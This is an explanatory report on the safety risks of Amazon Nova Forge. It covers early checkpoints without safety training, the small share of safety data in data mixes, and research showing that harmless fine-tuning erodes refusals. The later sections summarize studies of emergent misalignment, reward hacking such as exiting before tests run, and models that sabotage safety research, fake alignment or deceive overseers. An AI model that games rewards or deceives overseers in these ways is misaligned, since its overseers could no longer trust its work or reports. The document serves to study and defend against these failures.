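# Safety questions raised by Amazon Nova Forge custom model training

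## What Nova Forge offers and where safety training comes in

Amazon Nova Forge is a service that lets paying customers continue training Nova, Amazon's family of large language models, on their own data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, launched it on 2 December 2025. Before Forge, companies could already fine-tune finished models. Forge also gives them checkpoints from earlier stages of training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and training can resume from it. This access raises safety questions because Amazon teaches its models to refuse harmful requests only in the last stage, so a customer who picks an earlier checkpoint gets a model without that training.

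Amazon calls the resulting custom models "Novellas" and the approach "open training". "Open" here means that subscribers, but not the general public, can access the intermediate checkpoints. Customers train on SageMaker AI, AWS's machine-learning platform, and then import the custom model into Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models.

### Launch, price and access

AWS first offered Forge only in its Northern Virginia region, according to its general availability notice, *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). It has since extended the service to several regions, according to the overview page of its user guide, also titled *Amazon Nova Forge*.

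The launch announcement gave no price, but AWS told CNBC that Forge would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). CNBC's own story, which Newsio reposted, adds that the fee doesn't cover computing infrastructure or hands-on help from Amazon's engineers. AWS's pricing page mentions an annual subscription but sends readers to the Forge console for the amount. The $100,000 figure is a year old and comes from the press.

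Customers need Amazon's approval as well as payment to use Nova Forge. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* tells administrators to request access in the SageMaker console and wait for the Nova team to email its approval. This approval is the first check before a customer can get a model that has had no safety training, and the setup instructions give no criteria for it. Some of the technical documentation is also restricted, since AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* refers to confidential files, available only to subscribers, for the detailed setup of reinforcement learning.

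Amazon named Booking.com, Cosine AI, Nimbus Therapeutics, Nomura Research Institute, OpenBabylon, Reddit and Sony as early customers. Its own stores and Alexa teams also used Forge. Reddit is the most interesting case for safety because it wanted a model for content moderation. A moderation model has to read and classify abuse, so one that refuses to process abusive text is of little use. There are therefore legitimate reasons to want a model with less safety training than the standard one, although Reddit has not said which checkpoint it started from.

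### The problem Amazon says Forge solves

Amazon justifies the service with two criticisms of the alternatives. The first is that ordinary fine-tuning comes "too late in the development lifecycle", according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*. By then the model is largely formed, and a customer's examples change it only superficially.

The second complaint is that companies that train a model at length on only their private data tend to run into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on new data. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the current data, and if that data doesn't exercise an old skill, nothing stops the changes from damaging it. HKU SPACE's *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, a repost of an AWS blog post from June 2026, gives the example of a customer-service model that trains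 on a firm's support tickets and can then no longer reason about an ambiguous request or sustain a conversation over several turns.

Amazon's remedy is data mixing, which blends the customer's data with data Amazon used to train Nova. Someone who retrains an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) usually cannot do this, because the developer has not released the original training data. The remaining alternative is to train a model from scratch, which, according to CNBC, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

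The evidence that starting earlier helps consists mostly of customers' testimonials on Amazon's own product page, AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, reports there that its custom version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one coding measure and 16 on another. Nimbus, which develops drugs, reports gains of 20 to 50% over existing language models in predicting the properties of molecules. But Nimbus got its results with supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, the two methods that Amazon describes as coming too late, and none of the customers says which checkpoint it started from. The testimonials show that custom Nova models can do well on narrow tasks, but not that an early checkpoint was the reason.

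### Nova's training stages and the checkpoints they produce

In AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the Forge user guide, Amazon divides the training of a Nova model into four stages.

1. **Initial pre-training.** The model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in response to each batch of examples, stays constant.
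2. **Learning-rate ramp-down.** Training continues while the learning rate falls, so that the weights settle. For a sense of scale, AWS advises customers with very large datasets to train at a rate of about 0.0001 and then come down to about 0.000001.
3. **Context extension.** The model trains on longer inputs, which increases how much text it can handle at once.
4. **Instruction-following alignment and safety training.** The model learns to act on requests instead of merely continuing text, and to refuse harmful ones.

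Amazon publishes checkpoints from several stages of training. The set for Nova 1.0, which comes in Micro, Lite and Pro sizes, differs from the set for the newer Nova 2 Lite.

| Model | Amazon's label | Name in the training recipe | Stage it comes out of | Safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 1.0 (Micro, Lite, Pro) | PRE-TRAINED | `pretraining-text-partial` | 1 | No |
| Nova 1.0 (Micro, Lite, Pro) | MID-TRAINED, text only | `pretraining-text-full` | 3 | No |
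| Nova 1.0 (Lite, Pro) | MID-TRAINED, with images and other media | `pretraining-mm-full` | 3 | No |
| Nova 1.0 (Micro, Lite, Pro) | FINAL | `prod` | 4 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite | PRE-TRAINED | `pretraining-text-RD` | 2 | No |
| Nova 2 Lite | MID-TRAINED | `pretraining-text-CE` | 3 | No |
| Nova 2 Lite | FINAL | `prod` | 4 | Yes |

Only FINAL has undergone safety training. The last column follows from the order of the stages, and AWS confirms it elsewhere in the same chapter, where it says the pre-training checkpoints "have not undergone safety training".

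The labels are easy to confuse, though, because "FINAL" has had safety training and "PRE-TRAINING-Final" has not. In that passage AWS calls the early checkpoints PRE-TRAINING-Early, PRE-TRAINING-Mid and PRE-TRAINING-Final, which do not match the names in its own list. AWS also uses other names for the finished model in its blog posts and on its product page, including "post-trained" and "instruction-tuned". Anyone who needs to know which checkpoint a custom model started from should ask for the path in the training recipe and check whether it ends in `prod`.

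The mid-trained checkpoints could also cause confusion. According to the post that HKU SPACE reposted, they retain "some instruction-following behavior", even though instruction-following is listed under Stage 4. Perhaps some instruction data enters the mix earlier, but AWS does not explain this. Learning to follow instructions is separate from learning to refuse harmful ones. A mid-trained model may answer requests well enough in a quick trial to seem like a finished assistant, but that is no evidence that it will decline the requests it should.

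An early checkpoint continues text by following patterns in its training data. It isn't malicious, but any caution in its output comes from that data, not from deliberate safety training.

### Three ways to train further

Customers can continue from a checkpoint by three main methods, and they differ in what the customer has to supply.

**Continued pre-training** is further training on large amounts of raw text, and it changes a model's knowledge. The data is a file of plain passages with no questions or answers. One sample line in AWS's *Preparing data for CPT on Amazon Nova 2* is "Amazon SageMaker is a fully managed machine learning service". A real dataset might hold a manufacturer's maintenance logs. AWS recommends tens of billions of tokens and tells customers to plan for one of the other two methods afterwards so that the model can use its new knowledge.

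**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. A law firm might supply a few thousand contracts, each labeled with its category. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the desired answer. This sum is small when the model assigns the desired answer a high probability. AWS suggests thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task and warns that the method will not teach the model new facts.

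In **reinforcement fine-tuning**, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating answers it is given. A scoring function, often the customer's, rates the responses, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one example from AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, the model has to write a Python function that reverses a string, and the score can depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. In the sample recipe, the model generates four responses to each prompt. AWS supports this method only for Nova 2 Lite, and a customer can begin with as few as 100 examples.

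Both kinds of fine-tuning come in a full version, which updates every weight, and a lighter version called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For the Nova 1.0 models, AWS's *Nova Forge SDK* also lists direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

In all of these methods, the model learns only from the data or the score. A function that counts passed tests gives full marks to malware that passes them, while maintenance logs contain no refusals. If a customer starts from an early checkpoint and wants a model that refuses harmful requests, some part of the later training has to teach it to refuse.

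### How this differs from fine-tuning a finished model

AWS customers can fine-tune Nova without a Forge subscription. The subscription adds the earlier checkpoints, data mixing and the option of running reward functions, such as a chemistry tool that scores molecular designs, in the customer's own environment. A Forge customer who starts from FINAL is therefore doing something close to ordinary fine-tuning with better tools.

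The starting point makes a larger difference to safety. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model inherits the results of Stage 4 and risks weakening them, while someone who starts from an early checkpoint takes over the safety training from Amazon. AWS doesn't distinguish between these cases in its launch post, which says that data mixing helps to preserve a model's foundational skills, including "safety benefits". Mixing can preserve safety behaviour that a model already has. If the model has never had any, the mixed-in data would have to create it, which is harder and is a different claim to test.

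AWS supplies a Responsible AI Toolkit for customers who take on that job. It consists of training data for the mix, evaluations that measure whether a model rejects harmful content, and runtime controls that moderate the model's responses.

### The service in 2026

Amazon has kept developing Nova Forge while cutting back much of the Nova model family. On 28 July 2026 Business Insider reported that the company was reducing development of Nova Premier, Nova 2 Omni, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel. AWS set end-of-life dates in September for Premier, Canvas and Reel and announced none for Omni, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Besides Forge, Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic and the browser agent Nova Act stayed in development. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* also lists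 all four as continuing, and reports that an Amazon spokesperson denied the company was retreating from AI models.

Early access to Nova 2 Omni was one of Forge's attractions at launch, but Omni now gets little more than maintenance. eWeek also mentions job cuts in the part of Amazon that built these models, including jobs in model customization and in post-training, which includes safety training. It is not publicly known whether the cuts have affected Forge's safety data or customer support.

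The resources went to a new group, Frontier Model Research, which released its model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (weights) and uses 55 billion at a time, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). On Amazon's internal software-engineering test it scored 65.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.8 but well behind the current Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3. A year earlier, Amazon compared Nova 2 Lite, the model that Forge opened with, to small models such as GPT-5 Mini. The most capable Amazon model that outsiders can retrain is now much stronger than it was then.

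They don't need Forge to do it, either. The licence lets organizations run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo free of charge, subject to an acceptable use policy. They can download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon's moderation of responses does not apply on that hardware.

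The AWS product page now also offers Ergo and other developers' open-weight models, including Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen, under the Forge name, with training recipes from what it calls the AWS Forge team. AWS offers fine-tuning for Ergo, but continued pre-training that mixes in Amazon's own data remains part of Nova Forge. A customer who wants to start from an Amazon model before its safety training therefore still has to use Nova.

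## Choosing a checkpoint and a data mix

A Nova Forge customer chooses which checkpoint to start training from and how much of Amazon's data to mix with its own. These choices determine whether the finished model keeps the refusals Amazon trained into the checkpoint or has to learn them from the data mix.

### Amazon's advice for different customers

The simplest case is a customer that cares only about its own task, such as an insurer that sorts letters into categories. In the user guide's chapter on supervised fine-tuning, AWS tells such a customer to train the FINAL checkpoint on its own data, with no mixing. The model's refusals come from Amazon's training, and the insurer's letters contain nothing that calls for a refusal. The refusals may survive fine-tuning, but AWS warns in the same chapter that changing the model "can impact safety, fairness, and other properties".

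Lost refusals do little harm if the insurer's software sends the model letters and accepts only a category name in return. They would matter once the insurer used the same model in a chat interface.

For a customer that also wants good results on general benchmarks, AWS instead recommends starting from a PRE-TRAINED or MID-TRAINED checkpoint, "not FINAL", and mixing in Amazon's Nova data, because an intermediate checkpoint supposedly integrates the customer's data and Amazon's better. AWS suggests short trial runs with 10, 25, 50 and 75% Nova data. The customer then keeps the mix and checkpoint with the best combination of task and general scores.

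For safety, this advice should be reversed. A customer that wants general ability is often building an assistant that will receive all sorts of requests, so its model needs to be able to refuse more than the insurer's does. Yet AWS recommends a checkpoint that hasn't learned to refuse. The model has to learn this from the data mix, and the suggested trials don't measure whether it has.

AWS doesn't follow this advice consistently. In the same chapter, its Nova 1.0 recipe for data mixing loads the `prod` checkpoint, which is FINAL. In the tuning guide that HKU SPACE reposted, AWS recommends FINAL as the starting point for LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, and for smaller-scale continued pre-training "where preserving alignment matters more" than absorbing domain knowledge. So customers can mix data when starting from FINAL. This looks like the most cautious combination available, because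 the model starts with Amazon's refusal behavior and still trains on some safety data while it learns the new task.

The guide uses the term "base model" ambiguously, which could lead a customer to choose the wrong checkpoint. Its selection table recommends the "Nova base model" for supervised fine-tuning with a thousand or more examples. This could mean the "base checkpoint" that AWS contrasts with the instruction-tuned model on its product page, or a model with built-in protections, which is how the guide's passage on safety describes "base models".

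The remaining case is a customer that uses CCMS, the settings that let approved customers relax some runtime controls. AWS recommends that such a customer continue pre-training from a checkpoint that precedes safety training, since it can shape that model "more efficiently" to its own moderation requirements. This makes sense for a security company that needs a model to write sample malware, because the company doesn't first have to train away refusals. But the checkpoint also hasn't been trained to decline questions about weapons, which approval to generate security content doesn't cover. The company has to train in all the refusals it still wants through the data mix and later fine-tuning. AWS suggests adjusting the proportion of RAI data to suit, but doesn't say by how much.

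Since fine-tuning has to follow continued pre-training, the customer also has to decide which stage gets the RAI data. AWS's data-preparation guide for Nova 2 summarizes research in which mixing instruction examples into continued pre-training caused less forgetting than running the two stages in sequence. If the same is true of refusals, RAI data belongs in both stages. This is only a reasonable guess, though, because the research is about domain knowledge and general skills.

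### How mixing works, and how much of the mix is safety data

With mixing, Amazon's examples fill part of each training batch. If a change to the weights helps with insurance letters but damages translation, the error on Amazon's translation examples goes up, and training pushes the weights back. This protects only the behaviour that the mixed-in examples exercise, so coding problems will do little to keep a model from explaining how to make a weapon.

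Customers set percentages at two levels. One number fixes the customer's share of the whole run, and Amazon's data fills the rest. Within Amazon's part, the categories (code, chat, planning and so on) must add up to 100%. The share of RAI data in the whole run is therefore:

RAI share of the run = (1 − customer's share) × RAI share of Amazon's data

The guide's four main example mixes are all 50% customer data. The last column below applies them to a hypothetical run of 20,000 examples.

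| Amazon's example recipe | RAI data as a share of Amazon's data | RAI data as a share of the run | RAI examples out of 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 1.0, text | 1% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Nova 2, text | 1.5% | 0.75% | 150 |
| Nova 1.0, multimodal | 3% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Nova 2, multimodal | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The Nova 2 text figure is the sum of two categories, `rai` at 1% and `reasoning-rai` at 0.5%. With 32 examples per batch, an RAI example would appear about once every four batches.

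The Nova 2 multimodal recipe, for training that includes images and video, may still contain a little safety data. Its `text` category makes up 8% of Amazon's part, and AWS describes that category as a balanced pool drawn from the text-only categories. If RAI data made up 1.5% of that pool, the same share as in the Nova 2 text recipe, the run would contain 12 RAI examples.

These are example values that customers can change, and they don't seem to be carefully tuned. AWS reports that more than 20% video data helps multimodal models keep their general scores, yet its two multimodal examples use 18% and 15%.

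A small share of RAI data may be enough for a model that starts from FINAL, since it already refuses harmful requests and may need only a few examples to keep doing so. A model that starts from an early checkpoint may have to learn from the same 150 examples to refuse everything from fraud to bomb-making. Other categories, such as `chat`, could also contain refusals. AWS describes the RAI data as "cases and scenarios" about ethics, safety and responsible deployment, but doesn't say how many of them show a model declining something. Only tests on the trained model can show whether the examples are enough.

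Under this formula, a customer that raises its own share from 50% to 75% to improve task performance also cuts the RAI examples from 150 to 75, even though the RAI setting in the recipe hasn't changed. To get back to 150, the customer has to double the RAI share of Amazon's part to 3%.

AWS's tutorial on data mixing, *Nova Forge SDK series part 2*, says of RAI data to "always keep this non-zero to preserve safety behaviors". AWS doesn't enforce this. According to *Amazon Nova Forge SDK*, the documentation for AWS's Python toolkit, customers can switch mixing off by setting the share of their own data to 100%. The sample mix there is 30% code and 70% general data, with no RAI data. Another sample, in the user guide, lists sixteen categories, including law, medicine and entertainment, but not RAI data. A developer who copies either sample and fills in the numbers may train without any safety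 data and see no warning in the recipe.

The documentation also conflicts on where mixing is available. The toolkit's documentation limits it to HyperPod, AWS's system for large training clusters, while AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* limits it to serverless training and explicitly rules out HyperPod. Customers who plan to rely on RAI data should confirm that their setup supports mixing before preparing anything else.

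### Amazon's two assurances

AWS says in its launch post that data mixing helps preserve a model's "safety benefits", but it doesn't define or measure these benefits. The claim would reassure customers if AWS backed it up.

AWS could measure them without much difficulty by counting how many of a fixed set of harmful requests the FINAL checkpoint refuses, then repeating the count after fine-tuning on customer data alone and after fine-tuning with the mix. For early checkpoints, it could compare mixed runs with and without RAI data. AWS gives no such counts in the launch post, user guide or mixing tutorial. The claim is plausible for a model that starts from FINAL, since mixing does seem to protect other abilities, but safety data is such a small part of the example mixes that the protection may not extend to safety.

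AWS also claims in its user guide that it uses a "robust adaptation method" to minimize changes to the safety and fairness protections in its base models. It doesn't name the method, explain how it works or give any results. The method could be data mixing, LoRA, the low default learning rates or a hidden step in the training software. If it is data mixing, it doesn't apply to customers who train only on their own data, and if it is LoRA, it doesn't apply to those who train all the weights.

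An early checkpoint has nothing for the method to preserve, whatever the method is, so the assurance doesn't help the customers who most need one. AWS makes the claim in a passage that leaves end-to-end testing to the customer, and until AWS publishes more, customers have no good reason to test less because of the claim.

### What Amazon's forgetting experiment measured

The best published evidence for mixing is an experiment by AWS's applied science team in China, described in *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (AWS, 2026). The team trained a model to sort customers' comments about products into 1,420 categories arranged in four levels. One category covers how clear a camera's picture is at night. The team updated all the model's weights, using 14,511 comments for training and another 861 for testing.

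The team scored the sorting with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. To check for forgetting, the team used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to physics. For comparison, it trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on the same comments.

| Model and what the team trained it on | F1 on customer comments | MMLU accuracy |
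| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 2 Lite before fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Nova 2 Lite, comments alone | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite, three parts comments to one part Nova data | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B, comments alone | 0.55 | 0.0038 |

Nova lost more than a third of its MMLU score when it was trained on the comments alone. When a quarter of the data came from Amazon, the model lost almost nothing on MMLU and kept about two thirds of its gain on the task. That is a good trade-off for most businesses. But adding Amazon's data lowered task performance by five points, whereas AWS says in its tuning guide that task performance typically stays constant as the share of Nova data rises.

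MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen's 0.38% means that its answers were mostly in the wrong form. In the example AWS gives, Qwen responds to an algebra question by classifying it as a customer comment, with a field for the customer's emotion. Some of Nova's drop to 0.47 may have the same cause, but the post doesn't investigate this. This failure could make a safety test misleading. A model that classifies every request as a customer comment also gives no help to someone asking about explosives, so it would look safe until a user found a prompt that got it to answer normally.

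The experiment did not measure safety. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, and a model can score 0.74 while complying with every harmful request. AWS doesn't report how much of the Nova data was RAI data. At the proportions in the Nova 2 text recipe, the RAI data would have been about 73 examples. AWS also doesn't say which checkpoint the team trained, though the untrained baseline ran on Bedrock and was presumably the finished model. If so, the result is about preserving abilities a model already has, and it can't show that a mix would teach an early checkpoint to refuse harmful requests.

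AWS's other guidance has the same gap. The tuning guide reports general ability using a test of following instructions, a set of hard science questions and MMLU. In the mixing tutorial, AWS tells customers to run general benchmarks alongside tests of their own task, and to "promote to production" if scores on both MMLU and the task improve. A customer could follow that procedure and release a model without checking what it refuses.

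### The choices in order

1. **Choose the checkpoint.** FINAL is the safer default because it is the only one with refusals to keep. A very large text collection is a reason to start earlier: AWS recommends pre-trained checkpoints for more than 100 billion tokens, since they take in new material fastest. So is a product that has to generate what FINAL declines to. In both cases the customer should budget for safety training of its own. A few thousand labelled examples are a weak reason to give up Amazon's, unless a trial shows that the earlier checkpoint does much better.

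2. **Decide whether to mix.** A narrow classifier that outsiders can't prompt may not need Amazon's data, and mixing could cost it some accuracy. For an assistant open to the public, a few points of accuracy are a reasonable price. A customer that starts from an early checkpoint needs either RAI data or a good collection of its own refusal examples.

3. **Set the RAI share.** The recipe's value is a place to start. Since AWS already recommends trial runs with different amounts of Nova data, the customer can vary the RAI share too and count refusals each time. It should count refusals of harmless requests as well, because too much safety data could make the model overcautious.

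4. **Choose how much of the model to train.** LoRA has the better case at first. It is cheaper, and AWS says that training all the weights makes forgetting more likely. Restraint helps with LoRA too: in one of AWS's tests on medical questions, a second pass through the data lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 61.4%. None of this evidence is about refusals, but following it costs little.

5. **Decide which stage comes last.** AWS lists mixing for continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but not for reinforcement fine-tuning, so a model that finishes with reinforcement sees no RAI data in that stage. On SageMaker's managed training jobs the customer can raise a penalty that keeps the model's responses close to those it gave when the stage began. The penalty helps preserve whatever refusals the model has by then, strong or weak, and it can't add new ones. The case for ending with reinforcement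 is better task performance. If refusals drop, the customer can go back to the supervised stage and raise the RAI share before trying again.

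## How well safety training survives further training

A customer that starts from FINAL relies on Amazon's safety training to keep the model refusing harmful requests after the customer's own training. A 2023 study gives reason to doubt that it will. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and found that harmless data was enough to make it comply with harmful requests, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026).

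### How much harmless data it takes

Further training can quickly damage a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with safety training, on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then sent it harmful requests and had another model judge the replies.

| Further training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
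| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The runs that updated all the weights made five passes over the data, and training on 5,000 examples lowered the MMLU score almost to the level of random guessing. A customer would notice that such a model was broken.

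The last row is more worrying because the damage is easy to miss. The model lost only three points on MMLU but answered nearly half of the harmful requests. A customer that followed AWS's advice to check MMLU and its own task could well have released it. The effect varies by model, however. After the same LoRA training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 9% of harmful requests, up from 7%.

Many businesses train on narrower tasks than Alpaca's. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels and code. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate damaged safety much more. The higher rate also usually improved task accuracy, so a customer that chooses its learning rate by accuracy alone will tend to pick the more damaging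 one.

Screening harmful content out of the training data doesn't remove the risk. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found that data with no harmful content can still substantially weaken a model's refusals, although ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their tests.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. This can be enough because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that begins "I'm sorry" nearly always goes on to refuse. Harmless training examples mostly open by helping, so training on them shifts the opening words that refusals depend on. When Guo and colleagues forced models whose safety training had weakened to begin with "I'm sorry", harmful compliance fell by more than half in one model and to 2% in another,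 without retraining.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two related explanations from earlier research for why further training can weaken safety training. Refusals may depend on a small fraction of the weights, in which case further training can damage those weights while leaving most general knowledge intact. Models may also tend to revert to their pre-trained behaviour, which is known as elasticity. Because pre-training uses vastly more text than safety training, a model quickly returns to that behaviour when new training disturbs the weights.

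One experiment tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. The researchers had first worked out the direction in which the weights move when a model trains on harmful data. The harmless examples also pushed the weights that way. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A good safety result early in a run is therefore poor evidence that the finished model will be safe.

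Guo and colleagues propose that further training breaks what they call safety routing. A model learns to recognize harmful content during pre-training, and safety training links that recognition to a refusal. On their account, fine-tuning disrupts the link but leaves the recognition in place.

To find where refusals broke down, the researchers measured how sensitive they are to small changes in each block of weights. They took the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a refusal, averaged the matrix *gg*ᵀ over 100 safety examples, and used its largest eigenvalue as the sensitivity. After training on 100 harmless examples, this value was 11.2 times higher in the last layer, while the equivalent value for science questions was only 1.2 times higher. A refusal signal still built up from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it.

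Copying the last layer's internal state from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Almost nothing happens between the last layer and the output, so this comes close to copying the answer itself. The ease of repair is better evidence that the damaged model could probably still recognize harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. So few examples could hardly have taught the model what counts as harmful.

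### Models that take images, video or audio

Forge customers can also train on images and video. The largest safety losses from harmless data come from audio models, so they are only an analogy for Nova 2 Lite. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three audio models on harmless recordings. When they chose recordings that resembled harmful content, one of the models, Kimi-Audio, went from answering 4.6% of harmful spoken requests to answering 87.1%. With random recordings, it answered between 2.9% and 32.7%, depending on how many recordings they used. A typical customer should therefore expect less damage to safety training than the 87.1% result suggests, but can't predict how much.

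The audio models still recognized harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them. Roh and colleagues believe that text models lose both abilities, but the results of Guo and colleagues suggest otherwise.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, which reads text and images, on 1,500 examples that paired faces with racial stereotypes. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, and another model scored the worst of three answers from 0 to 100 for misbehaviour. The average score was 70.7 on questions with pictures and 41.2 on text alone. With a much smaller LoRA, the text score was only 1.2, close to its level before training, but the model still clearly misbehaved on questions with pictures. A customer that trains on images and tests only with text could miss the problem.

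### Emergent misalignment and customer-written rewards

Gulati and Raval trained a model to stereotype faces, and it then misbehaved when asked about ordinary photographs. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

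*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it improved the misaligned models. Plausibly, the model learns such characters in pre-training, and training on bad advice in one field makes it more likely to act like one of them in every field.

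The risk from supervised fine-tuning on real company data looks modest. In the OpenAI experiments, data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Reinforcement fine-tuning calls for more caution because the model learns whatever the customer's scoring function rewards. When the OpenAI team trained its reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, the model became misaligned, and a version without safety training became substantially more so. In supervised fine-tuning, prior safety training had made no meaningful difference. A Forge customer that starts from an early checkpoint and finishes with reinforcement fine-tuning may therefore be taking a larger risk than one that starts from FINAL.

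A customer who writes a reward badly can accidentally reward wrong answers. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. In a late 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

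Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios rose as the model learned to cheat. But they hinted at the cheats in the prompt, which a customer would have no reason to do. OpenAI found a milder effect. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment.

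Examples of cheating in an earlier stage of training can make a model more likely to cheat later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that if 1% of the supervised examples contain reward hacking, the behavior can return during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

The best case for reinforcement fine-tuning comes from a team made up mostly of AWS's own researchers. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the model's divergence from its starting point. The optimal result is:

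new probability of *r* ∝ old probability of *r* × exp(*g*(*r*) / β)

Here *r* is a way of answering and *g*(*r*) is its chance of earning the reward. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the proportion of safe answers stays the same. This is plausible when a mathematics checker gives the reward. But if a customer-service model is rewarded for resolving requests, it earns more by never refusing, because a refusal resolves nothing. Raising β, the penalty available on SageMaker's managed training jobs, limits the shift.

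In the team's experiments, harmful compliance fell by 3 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning. These averages cover different models, and the fall comes from a mathematics model that already answered more than 60% of harmful requests on the largest test before this training. Versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct give a fairer comparison, in which reinforcement learning also increased harmful compliance, but by less than supervised fine-tuning. On the same test, the original model answered 9.9% of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning version 15.7%, and two supervised versions 27.5% and 50.3%.

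A customer that can't rule out cheating could try inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. Jose and Stastny's models still cheated, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team found no benefit, so this isn't a dependable fix. A model given the same message in training documents endorsed it when asked, but then became more misaligned than it would have without the documents. That result is a warning for customers who hope to instil values through continued pre-training.

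### Defences and their limits

The effect of data mixing on safety depends heavily on which examples are added. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks with 1% safety data mixed in, slightly more than the share in Amazon's text recipes. The model answered an average of 59.2% of harmful requests when the safety examples were chosen at random, and 13.7% when they were chosen to fill gaps in its safety training.

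The full method needs access to the model's internal activity, but a simpler version needs only its answers. The customer sends the model harmful requests, keeps the ones it complies with, and pairs them with refusals. In the paper's tests, these examples consistently worked better than examples built from requests the model already refused. Forge customers set the share of Amazon's RAI data but don't choose the examples in it, so they would have to add these examples themselves.

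The amount of other data matters too. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the number of safety examples at 4,000 and varied the number of general ones from 4,000 to 20,000. More general data protected the model's abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

Mixing in safety data barely reduces some failures. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on acceptable research examples made four models misbehave in privacy-sensitive settings. Adding generic safety data didn't reliably help, even at four times the amount of training data. A customer whose model handles patient records probably needs safety examples about patient records.

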